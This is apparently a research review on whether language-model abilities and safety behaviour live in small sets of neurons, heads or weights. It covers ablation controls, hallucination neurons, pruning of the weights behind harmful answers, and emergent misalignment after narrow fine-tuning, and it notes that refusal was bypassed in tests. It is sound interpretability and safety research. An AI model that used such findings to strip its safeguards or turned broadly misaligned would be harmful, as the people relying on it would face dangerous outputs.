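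The strongest evidence is for mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the heads that Bair and colleagues chose on GSM8K also lowered accuracy on Arithmetic, a set of plain sums, by 60.2 points, while removing random heads made almost no difference. Luck in the selection is unlikely to explain this, because Arithmetic wasn't used to choose the heads. Broken text generation is also an unlikely explanation, because the model doesn't have to write out its reasoning for these sums. Two of the heads account for most of the loss, and Nikankin and others had already found in 2024 that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second.

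The evidence for swearing is weaker because Bair and colleagues had only 12 prompts for it, chose the heads using six of them and reported results on all 12.

An attention head can also matter for answering a particular format of question rather than for knowing a subject. In a search of Llama-3.2-3B for heads behind hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, removing one head cut the biology score from 64.5% to 23.4%, slightly below chance. Removing it had the same effect on MMLU, which covers different subjects with similar multiple-choice questions, but barely affected GSM8K, which isn't multiple-choice.

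### Removing another task's parts

A more direct test of general importance is to remove the parts chosen for a different task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, did this for six tasks in five models. For each task, they selected about 10% of the attention heads and blocks of neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. On most tasks, removing these did more damage than removing random parts of the same number and type. They then calculated

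specificity gap = loss from removing the task's own parts − average loss from removing the other five tasks' parts

With one selection method, removing a task's own parts hurt performance only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's parts. With a second method, the difference was 5.4 points. The selected sets had done more damage than random ones largely because sets for different tasks contained the same widely used blocks of neurons. Under the first method, the sets for two different tasks had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.56.

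When Li and Subramani selected individual neurons, removing a task's own neurons hurt that task far more than removing another task's neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for the top 0.1% of neurons in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing the neurons chosen for language tasks lowered accuracy on those tasks by 19.6 points and on other tasks by 0.4. Removing other domains' neurons lowered accuracy on the language tasks by 0.4. So some chosen sets pass this test, and small units seem more likely to pass than whole blocks.

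### Removal that improves a task

Removing heads can also improve a model. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, removed each head in turn from three 3-billion-parameter models and kept the ten whose removal helped a task most. They then tried all 175 sets of up to three of those ten, picked the best and tested it on new questions. Accuracy rose for all 12 combinations of model and task, most of all on Arithmetic, where SmolLM3 went from 70.4% to 83.5%. Some gains are small enough to be noise, such as eight more correct answers out of 500 on MBPP.

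Because Nguyen and colleagues chose the heads on separate questions, luck in the selection can't explain the large gains. But they report no results for random sets, so it is unclear how many other sets of three heads would also have helped. They also report results only for the task each set was chosen for, so other abilities may have suffered.

Nguyen and colleagues offer a possible explanation in a small model with three heads, three input features and two tasks. The first feature is irrelevant to task A, where its ideal weight is 0, but useful for task B, where its ideal weight is *a*. Training on both tasks gives it a weight of *a*/2, which leaves each task with an average squared error of *a*²/4. They prove that, when the weights start small enough, training concentrates each feature in one head, and the random starting weights determine which one. With probability 4/9, the head holding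 the first feature holds neither of the other two. Removing that head then reduces the error on task A to almost zero and raises the error on task B to about *a*².

The language models may not work this way, but the example shows that removing a head measures how much better or worse the rest of the model does without it. That difference can include the benefit of removing interference, so it doesn't measure how much of a skill the head stores.

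### Twelve neurons that carry a constant signal

Neurons can also matter for a task without carrying any information about the question. In an example the company Goodfire published in 2026, Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 chosen neurons changed the answer to "Simba" and lowered the probability of "Scar" to 0.24, whereas removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left it at 0.91. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, by Ömer Tekin Yavuz, uses smaller models and groups of 12 neurons to examine what such a result establishes.

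Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and measured the margin by which the model scored the right answer above the wrong one. Setting the 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons from the same layers to zero left it unchanged. Yavuz tested only one random group per question, but the result was consistent across questions. Zeroing the chosen group also reduced the margin on reworded questions and on ten new ones. For all 4,096 subsets of the group, the effect of zeroing the subset was almost exactly the sum of the effects of zeroing each of its neurons alone.

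Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with the values they take on other capital questions, and the margin did not change. The activations were nearly the same whichever city the question was about. Their typical size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their average by only 0.12. Later layers apparently depended on this steady input. Setting the neurons to zero removed it without removing any information about Paris or Stockholm.

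Comparing chosen neurons with random ones shows which have more influence on the answer. It cannot show whether the chosen neurons carry specific content, because a large constant signal also has a lot of influence. To find that out, a researcher has to use a content-matched control, which keeps the same neurons and changes only their values.

A second experiment used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the simpler question "Who is the main character?" into the run on the full question. Across three small models, the models then preferred the intermediate answer, "Simba", in 28 of 32 cases. Copying the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

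For these groups, the effect depended partly on which values were copied in. Values from an unrelated two-step question reduced the margin by about 85% to 92% in a typical case, so much of the effect came from losing the right values. But values from the matching simpler question reduced it by more than 150%, enough to reverse the answer. When Yavuz used the same neurons on other two-step questions, with each question's own intermediate answer, the margin typically fell by less than 20%.

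The subsets show that few of these groups were needed in full. On the *Lion King* question, as few as four of the 12 neurons were enough to reverse the answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Across all the questions, 17 of the 28 groups that reversed the answer contained two non-overlapping subsets that could each reverse it alone. This was more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for that comparison after seeing some of the data.

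The content-matched control has limits too. All the capital questions had the same format, so the constant neurons might carry information about the format. Using values from a different kind of prompt would test that. Neurons whose values matter may also be used in every task. When Ji and colleagues replaced the activations of their 90 neurons with averages over a whole response, accuracy still fell to zero on all four benchmarks.

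### The hallucination neurons re-examined

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *H-Neurons* that fewer than 0.1% of a language model's neurons are enough to predict hallucinations, which are plausible but false answers. They trained a classifier to distinguish true from false answers by how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output. They used an L1 penalty, as Bair and colleagues did, so most neurons received a weight of zero. On trivia questions, the classifier was 14 to 20 percentage points more accurate than classifiers trained on equal numbers of random neurons. Amplifying the neurons that predicted false answers also made models generally more likely to accept false premises and follow harmful instructions.

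An L1 penalty is a poor way to find a unique set of neurons. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and the classifier needs a total weight of 2 on them. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty, so which neuron the classifier keeps depends on small accidents in the data. An L2 penalty adds up the squared weights, giving 4, 4 and 2, so it is lowest when the two neurons share the weight equally.

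Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) therefore proposed five checks in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They applied the checks to Gemma 3 4B, and some of them to a medical version of the model, using one set of biomedical questions and two sets of general questions.

| Check | Reason for concern | Result for Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with neurons outside the set | More than about 30% of chosen neurons have a correlation above 0.7 | 19 of 22 |
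| Overlap between searches on resampled data | Average Jaccard overlap below 0.7 | 0.45 to 0.69 |
| Overlap between L1 and L2 selections | Below 50% | 0% to 25% |
| Suppression compared with random neurons in the same layers | No larger effect | Accuracy fell 2.4 points, against 1.4 for random |
| Overlap between datasets or models | Average Jaccard overlap near zero | 0 to 0.29 between datasets; no neuron common to all three |

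The classifier still predicted hallucinations, with an AUC of 0.974 on biomedical questions. But most of the chosen neurons had close substitutes, so the set was not unique, contrary to the claim.

There is only weak evidence for the causal effect that Cavus and colleagues also consider confirmed. Accuracy on trivia questions was 49.6% in the intact model, 47.2% with the chosen neurons suppressed and 48.2% with random ones suppressed. Their significance test compared suppressing the chosen neurons with leaving the model intact, not with suppressing random neurons. In the medical model, suppressing the chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while suppressing random ones raised it by 1.8. Suppressing random neurons changed accuracy twice as much, so the chosen neurons' effect could easily be noise. Cavus and colleagues note that they did not test whether suppression harmed the model's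 general ability.

It is less clear whether these neurons transfer between domains. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.783 when the training and test questions came from the same domain and 0.563 when they came from different domains. Cavus and colleagues found better transfer, with scores between 0.626 and 0.868 across their three datasets.

### Predicting hallucination from random neurons

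In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger random comparison with four models and four sets of medical questions. In each model, they took the layer that best predicted hallucination and trained one classifier on its most predictive neurons and another on the same number of random neurons from that layer. The best chosen sets reached an AUROC of 0.767 to 0.863. They beat the random sets by only 0.0016 to 0.0069, or by 0.0075 to 0.0130 when the researchers measured each neuron's contribution instead of its raw activation.

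Chosen neurons did better than random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50. By about 300 neurons, or 2% to 3% of the layer, the two kinds of set were nearly equal. This would happen if many neurons carry noisy copies of one signal. If the noise in each neuron were three times as large as the signal and independent across neurons, averaging 300 random neurons would cut the noise to about a sixth of the signal. Consistent with this, a single direction in the layer's activations gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.79.

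These results may differ from those of Gao and colleagues partly because their set for Llama-3.1-8B was so small, at about nine neurons. They also drew random neurons from the whole model, while Vankadaru and colleagues drew them from a layer already known to be informative. A classifier can also adjust to whichever neurons it receives, so a random set should do much better with a classifier than in a removal experiment.

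Being able to predict hallucination did not make it possible to control it. Adjusting the chosen neurons changed the model's output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95% range for the difference just included zero. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant benefit, though some had too few hallucinated answers to test this well.

### What each further control rules out

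Removing another task's parts is one way to test whether the chosen parts matter generally. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) also proposes comparing removals that do equal damage to the model's general language ability. A researcher could keep removing random parts until that ability has fallen as far as it did with the chosen set, then compare the losses on the task.

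Intervening on a chosen set may also do more damage because it changes activations more than intervening on a random set does. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a control for this in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers shifted the activations of neurons specific to one language towards their average for other languages, then shifted random neurons in the same layers by the same amount, relative to each neuron's normal variation. Shifting the random neurons did about 1% as much damage, so the size of the shift does not explain the difference.

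| Alternative explanation | Control | Result that would rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| General importance | Remove another task's parts, or random parts that do equal general damage | The chosen parts hurt their own task much more |
| A constant signal | Replace the activations with values from other inputs | The answer changes |
| A larger disturbance | Shift random neurons by the same relative amount | The random neurons do much less damage |
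| Redundancy | Test subsets of the chosen parts and separate sets outside them | No separate set has the same effect |
| Correlated substitutes | Remove unchosen neurons that correlate strongly with the chosen ones | The substitutes do much less damage |
| Selection on the test data | Choose the parts on one set of questions and test on another | The effect is about as large on the new questions |

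Redundancy is the hardest possibility to rule out. Testing every subset of the chosen group, as Yavuz did, can't detect a backup elsewhere in the model, and a full search for one would take far too long. The control for correlated substitutes would take much less computation. Cavus and colleagues propose it but have not yet run it on the hallucination neurons.

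## Is safety behaviour held in a small set of parameters?

Safety behaviour includes several things that may depend on different parameters. A model can refuse a harmful request, recognise that the request is harmful, explain why, or fail to write a useful answer even when it tries. The best evidence that a small set of parameters matters concerns the ability to write harmful answers. Removing about one weight in 100,000, or fewer, greatly weakened this ability in three models, while removing random weights had no effect. The models therefore needed those weights, but further training largely restored the ability, so the weights did not hold everything it requires.

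### Two claims from 2024

Wei and colleagues made an early claim that safety behaviour is held in a small set of parameters. They found that refusal in Llama 2 chat models depends on about 3% of the weights, and took this as a sign that safety training is brittle.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked at the activity of neurons instead. They trained three 7-billion-parameter models (Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma) to follow instructions, then trained a second version of each to prefer harmless answers. The training adjusted only multipliers on activations, so that each neuron kept its meaning. A neuron's score was the typical difference between its activations in the two versions:

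score = √(average of (activation in one version − activation in the other)²)

The average covers every token of the answers. Chen and colleagues kept the 20,000 highest-scoring neurons, which were 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.

To test these neurons, they ran both versions together and, at each token, copied the chosen neurons' activations from the safety-trained version into the other, which then produced the next token. Judging by their published scores on four sets of harmful requests, this recovered between 67% and 104% of the improvement from safety training. Copying activations from randomly chosen neurons, with the same number from each layer, had no effect. T-tests of the difference gave p-values between about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁸.

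Matching by layer rules out depth as the explanation, but the comparison still favoured the selected neurons over the random ones. The method picked the neurons whose activations differed most between the two versions, so copying them changes a lot, while copying a typical 3% to 6% of neurons changes little. Small random grafts of fine-tuned weights fail partly because they also change little.

Chen and colleagues' comparison with helpfulness training is more informative. They found that the key neurons for helpfulness were often also key neurons for safety, and that giving the shared neurons their values from the helpfulness-trained model made the models less safe. The effect therefore depends on the values as well as the choice of neurons. But the copied safety values came from a complete run of the safety-trained model, so they include the effects of changes in earlier layers. These neurons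 carry much of the effect of safety training, but the parameter changes behind that effect may be elsewhere.

### Finding the weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, make the strongest case for a small set of weights. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. Their score is SNIP with its sign kept:

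score = average of *w* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *L* is the loss on a harmful answer, which is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. Deleting a weight lowers the loss by about its score, so a weight with a negative score makes the answer more likely, and one with a positive score makes it less likely. Ordinary SNIP can't distinguish the two.

The selection has three steps:

1. Score every weight on 412 harmful requests and answers, and list the weights with the most negative scores.
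2. Score every weight on 412 ordinary instructions, this time with absolute values, and list the weights with the highest scores.
3. Set to zero the weights that are on the first list and not on the second.

The second list was 10 to 17.5 times as long as the first, so the method protected far more weights than it marked for possible removal. It removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in an 8-billion-parameter model.

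Orgad and colleagues tested the pruned models on 150 harmful requests from a different dataset. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for willingness and useful detail, so an answer that agreed to help but gave no real information scored low. Refusals also score low, even when the model is able to give a harmful answer, so they used tests designed to get past refusal. In five additional kinds of adversarial test, pruning lowered the average score by 32% to more than 99%, depending on the test and the model. The one exception in those tests was at an intermediate setting, where the pruned Llama model scored higher than the intact one (0.245 versus 0.218).

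The size of the effect is less certain in the hardest test, in which the researchers had disabled refusal. On validation requests, the best settings lowered the harmfulness score by 82% to 95% and reduced accuracy on trivia questions by at most five percentage points. But those requests came from the same dataset as the ones used to choose the weights, and the researchers picked the best of many settings. On the separate dataset, Llama's score fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.35. After pruning, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.13 and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 0.46.

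### Random weights and next-ranked weights

For their random control, Orgad and colleagues removed the same number of weights from each weight matrix, with the same distribution of weight sizes. Over three draws, this changed neither the harmfulness of the answers nor the models' general ability. Three draws are too few for a rank test to reach significance, but a lucky draw is unlikely to explain such a large and consistent difference. The bigger limitation, as in other removal experiments, is that the control is easy to pass, and the researchers say they expected this result.

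A harder control kept the top-ranked weights and removed the next-ranked ones. This also reduced the harmfulness of the models' answers, but consistently by less than removing the top-ranked weights did. The gap was large in the Qwen models but modest in Llama, where removing the next-ranked weights did more damage to instruction following. The ranking is therefore informative, but weights below the cut-off also matter for harmful answers, so the cut-off doesn't mark the edge of a separate store.

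The chosen weights are few, but they are spread across many layers. In Llama, removing them from a run of consecutive layers had the full effect only when the run covered half of the layers. In the Qwen models, even half was not enough. The weights for refusal, by contrast, could be narrowed down to a run of at most about a sixth of the layers.

### One mechanism for many kinds of harm

If a model uses one shared mechanism to write harmful answers, removing weights chosen using one type of harm should also reduce other types. Orgad and colleagues chose weights using requests about a single type, such as malware, excluding any that also involved the type they planned to test. Removing these weights substantially reduced harmful answers of the other types, including hate speech and instructions for physical harm. The sets chosen for different types of harm also overlapped more with each other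 than with a set chosen for trivia. How much the safety regions found by repeated searches overlap is a separate question.

This is good evidence that the weights are not specific to one topic, but they might still support something narrower than harmfulness. Several of the harmful answers in the paper's examples are numbered guides, and weights that help a model write such guides on forbidden topics would also transfer between types of harm. Protecting the weights that ordinary instructions need should exclude weights for numbered lists in general, but may not exclude weights for giving practical advice on sensitive subjects.

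The side effects suggest the same. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2.3%. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model still answered most of them, but apologised in 73.0% of cases, which it had never done before. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the weights are closely tied to subjects the models have learned to refuse.

They also tested whether any ability would look separable under their method. They chose weights using 1,000 trivia questions, removed increasing numbers of those weights, and found that harmful writing declined roughly in line with factual accuracy. Factual knowledge was not separable in this way, so the method doesn't make every ability look separable.

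The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because the harmfulness score rewards specific and relevant information. A model that has lost many facts should therefore score lower on harmfulness, whereas a model can answer trivia without being able to write harmful text. A narrow harmless skill, such as writing recipes, would be a fairer control. Orgad and colleagues accept that other abilities might be separable, and removing certain attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B damages its arithmetic, which suggests that harmful writing is not the only separable ability.

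### What the pruned models kept

The table shows what happened to other abilities in two of the models. The researchers bypassed refusal before measuring the results in the first four rows, because the pruned models refused nearly every request that mentioned harm, including requests to explain it.

| | Llama 8B, intact | Llama 8B, pruned | Qwen 14B, intact | Qwen 14B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
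| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests recognised | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Trivia questions answered correctly | 68% | 64% | 69% | 65% |
| Average on general benchmarks | 63% | 58% | 66% | 62% |

Pruning reduced harmful writing much more than any other ability, so writing harmful content is at least partly separate from understanding harm. But pruning also damaged other abilities. The pruned Llama model called nearly a third of harmless requests harmful, and both models lost about four or five points on general tests. Some of the pruned models' answers to harmful requests were meaningless repetition. In the Qwen model, the coherence of these answers fell from 0.96 to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, so part of the drop in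 harmful writing may come from difficulty writing anything at all on such topics.

Orgad and colleagues also chose separate sets of weights for refusing, explaining and detecting harm. Any two of the sets had a Jaccard overlap below 0.033. Yet removing the weights for one ability sometimes impaired another, so a low overlap doesn't make two abilities independent. In Llama, the researchers could not separate detection from other abilities. As they removed more of the detection weights, the model became less accurate at both detecting harm and answering trivia, and its writing became less coherent.

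Further training on harmful examples largely restored harmful writing in the pruned models, so most of the underlying knowledge must have survived the pruning. The recovery was incomplete, because some of the new answers had the form of a harmful answer without the useful content, and an AI judge rated them less useful than those of unpruned models after the same training. Orgad and colleagues therefore claim that the weights are necessary for harmful answers, but not that they are sufficient, and the claim of necessity applies only to the model before retraining.

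### How training changes the result

Harmful writing was easier to separate from other abilities in models with more safety training. Without reducing trivia accuracy by more than five points, pruning could lower the harmfulness score by only 47.5% in the original Llama-3.1-8B, which had no training as an assistant, but by 92.2% in the instruction-tuned version.

The published checkpoints of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, show when the change occurs. With refusal disabled and the loss of trivia accuracy limited to ten points, pruning lowered the score by 38.5% after the model had learned from example answers, and by 94.1% after the next stage, DPO, which trains a model to prefer some answers over others. The stages differ in more than the training method, and Orgad and colleagues say that only a controlled experiment could show whether DPO is the cause.

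Model size also affects how well harmful writing can be separated from general ability. The researchers could not separate the two in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They could in the 7-billion-parameter model, but with a significant trade-off, and separation worked best in the two larger models. A result from one model may therefore not hold for a smaller one, or for the same model at an earlier stage of training.

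### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

In 2025 Jan Betley and others trained models to write insecure code and found that the models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answers unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It raises the question of where safety behaviour is held, because training on a narrow task may affect other behaviours by changing parameters they share.

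Orgad and colleagues tested this with three kinds of bad advice, on medicine, extreme sports and finance. They chose weights using 1,000 examples of one kind, set those weights to zero, and then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 other examples. They counted an answer as emergent misalignment only if it was coherent, misaligned and unrelated to the training subject.

Pruning reduced emergent misalignment in every model and for every kind of advice. It often worked even when the weights were identified using one kind of advice and the model was trained on another. Removing a random set of weights of the same size did not help in any of three draws. Removing the weights for harmful answers helped only occasionally, and by less. Emergent misalignment and harmful answers therefore seem to depend largely on different weights, and "safety" is too broad a name for what either set supports.

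The pruned models learned to give the bad advice as well as unpruned models did, so pruning had not simply blocked learning. Pruning did have drawbacks in some cases, including a significant drop in coding ability when the researchers pruned the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model using the advice on extreme sports.

The results within one kind of advice may look slightly better than they should, because the researchers chose the number of weights to remove that gave the lowest rate of emergent misalignment after training on that same kind. The transfer between kinds is therefore better evidence.

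Training on 5,000 examples did not rebuild the broad misbehaviour elsewhere in the network, even though training on harmful examples easily restored harmful writing. This may be because the training did not specifically reward the broad behaviour. A model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming hostile on other subjects, so the training could succeed without restoring the broad behaviour by another route.

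### Barring directions in activations and in weights

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, studied the same problem in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using directions instead of individual weights. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the model read the same answer twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Nadaf took the difference in the residual stream between the two readings and kept the four strongest directions for each of four subjects. The directions for different subjects overlapped about 650 times as much as random directions would.

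Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activations at three layers. If the columns of *U* are the directions, each activation vector *h* becomes

new *h* = *h* − *UU*ᵀ*h*

In a separate experiment, Nadaf left the activations alone and removed the same directions from the weight updates.

| What Nadaf barred during fine-tuning | Broadly misaligned answers |
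|---|---|
| Nothing (activation experiment) | 27.7% |
| Persona directions in activations | 0.0% |
| Random directions in activations | 27.5% |
| Nothing (weight experiment) | 26.7% |
| Persona directions in weight updates | 26.6% |

This striking contrast has several limits. It comes from one model, with one random draw for each comparison. The random subspace had the same number of dimensions as the persona subspace, but may have carried less of the model's activity. Blocking the directions in activations also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which fell from 0.902 to 0.000 on Nadaf's measure, so the intervention may prevent the model from playing any bad character. The two experiments also trained different weight matrices, so they differ in more than where the intervention was applied.

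A matrix's output along a direction can also change while its weights along that direction stay fixed, because the output *Wx* depends on the input *x*. Blocking updates to *W* along the persona directions keeps *UU*ᵀ*W* fixed, but training elsewhere in the network changes *x*, which can change *UU*ᵀ*Wx*. This could explain why the weight experiment had no effect.

Nadaf also tried a different constraint on the weights, based on directions from the weight changes of models that were already misaligned. The rate of misaligned answers fell slightly, from 22.6% to 20.9%. A more sensitive measure based on probabilities fell 3.6 times as far as with random directions, although the p-value for that fall was 0.052 when Nadaf treated each prompt as one observation. Directions that matter in activations apparently do not reliably predict which weight changes matter.

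These results are compatible with the pruning experiments, even though both used the same Qwen model, because Orgad and colleagues deleted individual weights, while Nadaf barred directions that each involve many weights. The same distinction applies to 2025 work by Kaustubh Ponkshe and others, who looked for safety-specific linear subspaces of the weights and, according to Orgad and colleagues, found none that were cleanly separable. A model could still depend heavily on a few individual weights for one ability without reserving whole directions for safety.

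### Training the weights that matter for safety

A localisation method could also tell developers which weights to train to make a model safer, or which to leave alone when they train it for something else. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, tested both uses against random selection. Their score for a weight is

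|σ · ∂*S*/∂*w*|

*S* is the average probability, estimated by a second model, that the answers to harmful requests are safe. σ, a standard deviation computed from the model's weights, estimates how far training is likely to move a weight.

For the first use, they took models without explicit safety training and trained 1% of each model's weights for 100 steps on examples of safe answers. The table shows the percentage of requests in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, that each model fully complied with.

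| Model | Before training | Random 1% | Highest-scoring 1% | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.4 | 61.2 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.1 | 46.2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.2 | 32.7 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

The paper's text gives 35.0 and 9.1 for the random and chosen weights in Llama, but the gap is large either way. The chosen 1% did almost as well as the whole model, so the method is useful at these settings. But a random 1% might still be able to learn to refuse, because Qi and colleagues report one learning rate for this training, 0.00002, and random masks usually need a much higher rate than chosen ones.

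### Protecting safety during other training

The second use is better evidence that the score measures something relevant to safety. Fine-tuning a chat model on an ordinary task can make it less safe, so Qi and colleagues trained only the 10% of weights with the lowest safety scores and froze the rest. They compared this with training a random 10%. The table shows the results of training on school mathematics (GSM8K).

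| Model | Harmful requests followed: before | After training random 10% | After training lowest-scoring 10% | Mathematics accuracy: random 10% | Mathematics accuracy: lowest-scoring 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.0% | 26.1% | 15.6% | 77.8% | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.0% | 43.4% | 32.6% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.0% | 23.7% | 13.1% | 80.9% | 81.3% |

The models learned mathematics equally well in both arms, so neither a poor learning rate for the random weights nor a failure to learn with the lowest-scoring weights can explain the difference. Training on news classification and medical questions gave similar results. Across all three tasks, compliance with HarmBench requests rose by 8.8 to 11.4 points after training random weights and by no more than 1.1 points after training the lowest-scoring ones. On a second, harder set of requests, the rises were 15.3 to 17.8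 points and at most 2.0 points, respectively.

This resembles the result for language neurons, where choosing what to train mainly prevented damage. Here too, the explanation may not be specific to safety. Weights with low safety scores may have little influence on anything the model already does, in which case training them would protect its other abilities just as well. These low-scoring weights may also be concentrated in certain layers or types of matrix, since the highest-scoring weights in these models tend to be in the middle layers, especially in the attention value matrices. Qi and colleagues describe drawing the random weights uniformly, without matching them on layer or weight size, and don't state how many sets they drew.

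Choosing whole layers has worked less well. When the fine-tuning set contained larger amounts of harmful data, freezing the layers identified as important for safety preserved refusal no better than freezing the same number of other layers.

Qi and colleagues' experiment also leaves open which weights have to stay frozen. Their method froze 90% of the model, including many weights with middling scores, so it doesn't show that safety depends on the few with the highest scores. A follow-up experiment could freeze only the highest-scoring 1% and train a random 10% of the remaining weights. If the model stayed safe, protecting that 1% would be enough. If it became about as unsafe as when a random 10% of all weights is trained, safety would depend on many more weights than that 1%.

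## Do repeated searches find the same parameters?

If one particular set of parameters holds a capability, every sound search should find nearly the same set, even with new example questions, a new random seed or a different scoring method. Repeated searches of one model do find sets that overlap far more than random sets would, but much of the overlap consists of parameters that the model needs for almost everything. Low overlap is also hard to interpret, because it may mean only that the search is unstable.

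### How much overlap chance produces

Suppose two searches each pick a share *p* of a model's parameters completely at random. A given parameter is in both sets with probability *p*², and in at least one of them with probability 2*p* − *p*². In a large model the expected Jaccard overlap is therefore very close to

*p*² / (2*p* − *p*²) = *p* / (2 − *p*)

If each set contains 1% of the parameters, the chance level is 0.01/1.99, or about 0.005. At 50% it is 0.33, so an overlap of 0.3 would be far above chance for the 1% sets but slightly below chance for the 50% sets. If the two sets contain different fractions of the parameters, *p* and *q*, the chance level is *pq* / (*p* + *q* − *pq*).

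Some studies report a joint overlap for ten sets: the parameters in all ten divided by the parameters in any. The chance level is then

*p*¹⁰ / (1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰)

If ten sets are drawn independently at random, each containing 1% of a model's weights, the chance that a given weight is in all ten is about 10⁻²⁰, so one wouldn't expect any weight of a 7-billion-parameter model to be in all of them. If each set contains 20% of the weights, the chance for a given weight is still only about one in ten million.

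Joint overlap is also a much stricter measure than pairwise overlap. Suppose a region exists, and each search independently finds each of its parameters with probability 90% and picks no others. The same formulas apply, with 0.9 in place of *p*. Two such searches have an overlap of 0.82, but ten have a joint overlap of only 0.35.

Dividing an overlap by its chance level can make weak agreement look strong. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) searches for neurons that help to recognise machine-written text, separately for each model that wrote the text. The average overlap between two of the resulting sets is 0.073, about 24 times the chance level of 0.003. That chance level implies sets of about 55 neurons out of 9,216, so two sets typically share seven or eight neurons, and some share none.

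### Ten searches for a safety region

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated four published searches for the parameters behind safe behaviour. The first scores individual weights with SNIP or Wanda, as Wei and colleagues did before removing safety-relevant weights. SafeNeuron picks rows and columns of weight matrices that matter for every harmful request in a set. NLSR trains LoRA matrices for safety and keeps their largest entries. SafeLayer searches for a set of consecutive layers.

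For each of the first three methods, they used ten sets of harmful requests, one from the original work and nine newly sampled from a public collection. They then searched once more with ordinary instructions, removed from all ten regions any parameters that search selected, and measured the joint overlap again. The first two number columns below show their results for one model per method, and the last column shows a bound that follows from those results.

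| Search | Model | Joint overlap of ten regions | After removing parts that ordinary instructions also select | Share of the common core that ordinary instructions also select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, top 1% of weights | Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.20 | at least 39% |
| Wanda, top 1% of weights | Llama 2 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | at least 66% |
| SafeNeuron | Llama 2 7B | 0.62 | 0.16 | at least 88% |
| NLSR | Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.08 | at least 86% |

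Across all the models and cut-offs that Li and colleagues tested, the joint overlap lay between 0.28 and 0.72, except for NLSR on Mistral 7B, which scored 0.01. They compare these values with the ideal of 1 and conclude that current methods don't find a stable region that is independent of the data. But 0.28 is far higher than chance would produce, and it is roughly what we would expect if ten searches each found 88% of a real region. So we can't tell from the joint overlap alone whether the searches were imprecise or the region doesn't exist.

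NLSR's low score may be weak evidence about safety, because many different pairs of matrices can produce the same LoRA update. Two training runs could therefore reach the same update with different matrix entries.

Two further results count against the idea that every search finds a noisy copy of the same region. If that were true, the choice of requests shouldn't matter, but it did. With SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B, after ordinary-task parts were removed, adding a ninth sample from the public collection as the last set lowered the joint overlap by 3.3%, while adding the original set last lowered it by 23.7%. The nine samples had almost the same content, and the original set differed slightly from them.

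Li and colleagues also ran searches on single topics, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, topics with more similar requests gave regions that overlapped more, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. These correlations come from only five topics (ten pairs), and some are not statistically significant. For SafeNeuron, with 12 topics, the correlations were 0.12 to 0.28.

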